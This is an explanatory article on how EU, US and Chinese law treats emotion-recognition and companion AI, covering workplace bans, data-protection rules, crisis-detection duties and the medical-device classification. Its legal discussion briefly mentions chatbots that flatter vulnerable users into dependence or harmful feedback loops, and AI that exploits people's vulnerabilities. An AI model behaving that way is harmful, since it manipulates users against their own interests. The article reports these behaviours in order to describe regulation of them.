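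The exclusion for visible expressions creates a similar temptation. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* lists frowns, smiles and movements of the hands, arms or head, and the recital also mentions a raised voice. Telling a user "You're talking louder than usual" therefore only requires detecting an expression, while "You sound angry" requires inferring an emotion. Wolters Kluwer notes a concern that developers will say their software only detects expressions when it actually infers emotions.

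### The ban in workplaces and schools

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data and extends it to inferences about intentions, in line with the Act's general definition, although the wording of the ban mentions neither.

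The Act gives both scientific and moral reasons for the ban. Recital 44 cites the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues found roughly the same faults in facial expressions as signs of emotion, and Amin and colleagues saw them when their stress detector was used with an unfamiliar wristband. The other reason is the imbalance of power at work, where an employee who dislikes being monitored can't easily refuse her employer.

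"Workplace" covers offices and remote work, and the ban applies from recruitment to dismissal. It doesn't protect everyone present. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the Commission's example of a call centre, which may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger but may analyse its customers' voices. Wolters Kluwer adds that the call centre must then make sure the software doesn't also pick up the employees' emotions.

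In education, the guidelines ban emotion recognition in admission tests but not in an online language course. By that reasoning, Picard's imagined piano teacher, which would watch pupils for frustration, would be illegal in a school if it detected frustration from their faces or voices. A pupil could probably still use it at home in an app.

The exceptions to the ban are narrow. Wolters Kluwer explains that the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression at work, even if the employer presents it as a wellness programme. The safety exception might cover a system that measures a construction worker's stress or attention to prevent accidents, but only if nothing less intrusive would work. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

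### Legal but high-risk

Emotion recognition is legal in the EU outside workplaces and schools, but the Act lists it as high-risk. The provider will have to manage known risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people. An assistant that estimates its user's stress every evening almost certainly profiles that user, so the exemption would not apply.

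These duties have not started yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, and on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
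| High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* places the duty to inform on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system. This works for a shop with a camera but fits a personal assistant badly, because the Act doesn't treat someone who uses AI for private purposes as a deployer. The company that runs the assistant may count as the deployer instead, and its safest course is to tell the user what it tries to infer.

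Article 5 also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system must also distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of AI that targets older people with scams. An assistant that waited until a user sounded lonely and then sold her a subscription wouldn't necessarily break this rule, because Article 5 doesn't list loneliness. A separate ban on manipulative techniques might apply, but it too requires significant harm.

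### Heartbeats as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the AI Act does. It gives extra protection to special categories of data, which companies usually need explicit consent to process in a consumer app. Häuselmann, Sears and colleagues (2023) point out in *EU law and emotion data* that emotion data is not one of these categories, which leaves people without comprehensive protection and developers unsure what to do.

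Health data, including information that reveals someone's mental health, is a special category with extra legal protection. A single pulse reading may reveal very little, but months of heart rate readings and poor sleep, combined with an estimate of low mood, probably qualify. Biometric data qualifies only when a company uses it to identify someone, so a recording of someone's voice doesn't get this protection just because software analyses its tone.

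The GDPR still covers ordinary personal data, which includes both the raw signals and what the assistant infers from them. The user can ask for a copy of this data and dispute an inference she thinks is wrong, such as "stressed at ten past six". The company needs a lawful reason to keep the data and can't freely reuse it to sell advertising.

The United States has no general federal law like this, so much depends on the state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of the eye, hand or face. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. The law doesn't list heart rate or skin conductance. It may cover software that maps the points of a face to detect a frown. A company whose software measures only the pitch and loudness of a voice has a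 better argument that it isn't collecting voiceprints.

Washington's My Health My Data Act comes closer to covering what an assistant does. It protects vital signs, as well as health information that a company infers from non-health data, such as when it infers depression from someone's shopping.

Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. It clearly covers EEG readings. Skin conductance is harder to classify, because sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands but the electrodes measure sweat. The better reading is probably that nerve activity is inferred from the sweat, which would exclude skin conductance. Colorado's protection applies only to data that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification, so it may not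 cover a stress reading.

### Laws that require a service to notice

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services, such as companion apps, that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of talking. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists work assistants, customer service and education among the exclusions. These services are excluded only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so a companion app labelled a work assistant is still covered.

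The first draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published in December 2025, would have required more emotional monitoring. It required providers to be able to recognise users' states, and to assess their emotions and how dependent they were on the service. If a user explicitly talked about suicide, a human had to take over the conversation.

Neither of these requirements is in the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). It still requires providers to identify risks to users' safety promptly and to be able to warn of excessive dependence. Their duties then depend on what they discover:

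| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user prominently that the content comes from AI |
| Extreme emotional swings | Respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| A clear threat to life or health, such as self-harm, or a major financial loss | Intervene, for example by offering help, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |

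Not looking for distress would be a risky way for a provider to try to avoid these duties, because the safety assessment it must send to regulators covers how it identifies users in extreme situations. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, describes the rules simply as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. In practice, a provider therefore needs some way to recognise distress, but the text of the rules does not require a camera or a pulse sensor.

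Some duties don't depend on the user's state. Providers must remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use, although Latham & Watkins' summary ties the reminder to signs of dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to hold her attention. Providers also may not flatter users into emotional dependence or make replacing their social life a goal of the service. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when someone is harmed, but the authorities can also order a service to shut down.

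In the United States, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The Californian law requires operators to have a protocol that stops the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. New York requires a similar referral and reasonable efforts to detect when users express these thoughts. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* describes the Californian law less specifically, as requiring providers to prevent conversations about suicide and self-harm.

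Neither law requires a company to estimate stress or loneliness. New York's law could apply to an assistant that does, because its definition of a companion includes asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. An assistant that also remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a personal dialogue comes closer to meeting that definition, unless its maker designs and markets it mainly for productivity.

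The American laws require the company to tell the user about help, while China's can require it to tell someone else, which makes a false alarm much more serious. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of whom are in danger, and its detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. A user can dismiss a needless message about a crisis line in a few seconds, but nearly 10,000 needless calls to relatives would spread private and mistaken information that nobody could take back. The Chinese rule requires the danger to be clear before the company contacts anyone, which should exclude weak readings, but it makes no exception for an adult who has asked the company not to call.

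California may require more. A bill before its Assembly in April 2026 dealt with "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of *AB 1988* (2026) that flattering chatbots can trap vulnerable users in a feedback loop that reinforces harmful beliefs. A pause might break the loop, but it would also cut off someone who had turned to the chatbot because nobody else was awake.

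### When a stress feature becomes a medical device

In both the US and the EU, whether a product is a medical device depends more on the maker's intended purpose than on the sensor. US law excludes from this category software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leaves low-risk wellness products largely alone, and its guidance on them, revised in January 2026, counts stress management as a wellness purpose. A watch marketed to help its owner relax is therefore a wellness product, while one marketed to detect or treat an anxiety disorder is a medical device, even if both use the same pulse data.

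The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly excludes lifestyle and well-being software. It covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. If software gives information for medical decisions, an outside body must generally check it before sale. A mood diary could stay outside the regulation, but would probably come within it if the maker claimed that it could predict a relapse of depression.

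A maker that calls a reading "wellness" avoids a medical review, but the label doesn't make the reading more accurate or stop an anxious owner from treating it as a diagnosis. A product that makes no medical claim will also struggle to qualify for the medical exception to the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

### One assistant, at home and at work

Suppose the woman with the watch lives in the EU and talks to her assistant in the evening. It compares her voice with recordings from earlier weeks, infers that she is under strain and suggests a break.

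This is legal at home. The assistant is probably an emotion recognition system, because it uses her voice and strain is close to stress. If so, the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027. The company should already be telling her about the feature. It also needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for analysing her voice. Explicit consent is the safest, since months of such readings could reveal something about her mental health. Suggesting a break doesn't make the assistant a medical device. If it worked only from a transcript, the emotion-recognition rules would probably not apply, but the GDPR still would.

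The next morning, her employer installs the same assistant on her headset. It detects the same strain in her voice and makes the same suggestion, but now the ban applies. It applies even though her employer wants to help and she agreed, because it has no exception for consent. Corporate wellness programmes, which the University of Pittsburgh lists among the uses for its assistant, are a risky EU market for any product that infers stress from the body.

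The answer is less certain if an employee brings her own assistant to work and her employer never sees the readings. The ban covers use "in the areas of workplace", and she is at work. But its main purpose is to protect employees from their employers, which is a good argument for allowing a private app on her own phone, though the Court of Justice could disagree. The argument is much weaker if the company pays for the app or receives a weekly summary of the readings.

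The employer has other ways to help her rest. If she operates a crane, the employer could use a system that detects fatigue, provided that nothing less intrusive would keep people safe. If she works in an office, the software could suggest a break every ninety minutes, since a timer doesn't infer anything about how she feels.
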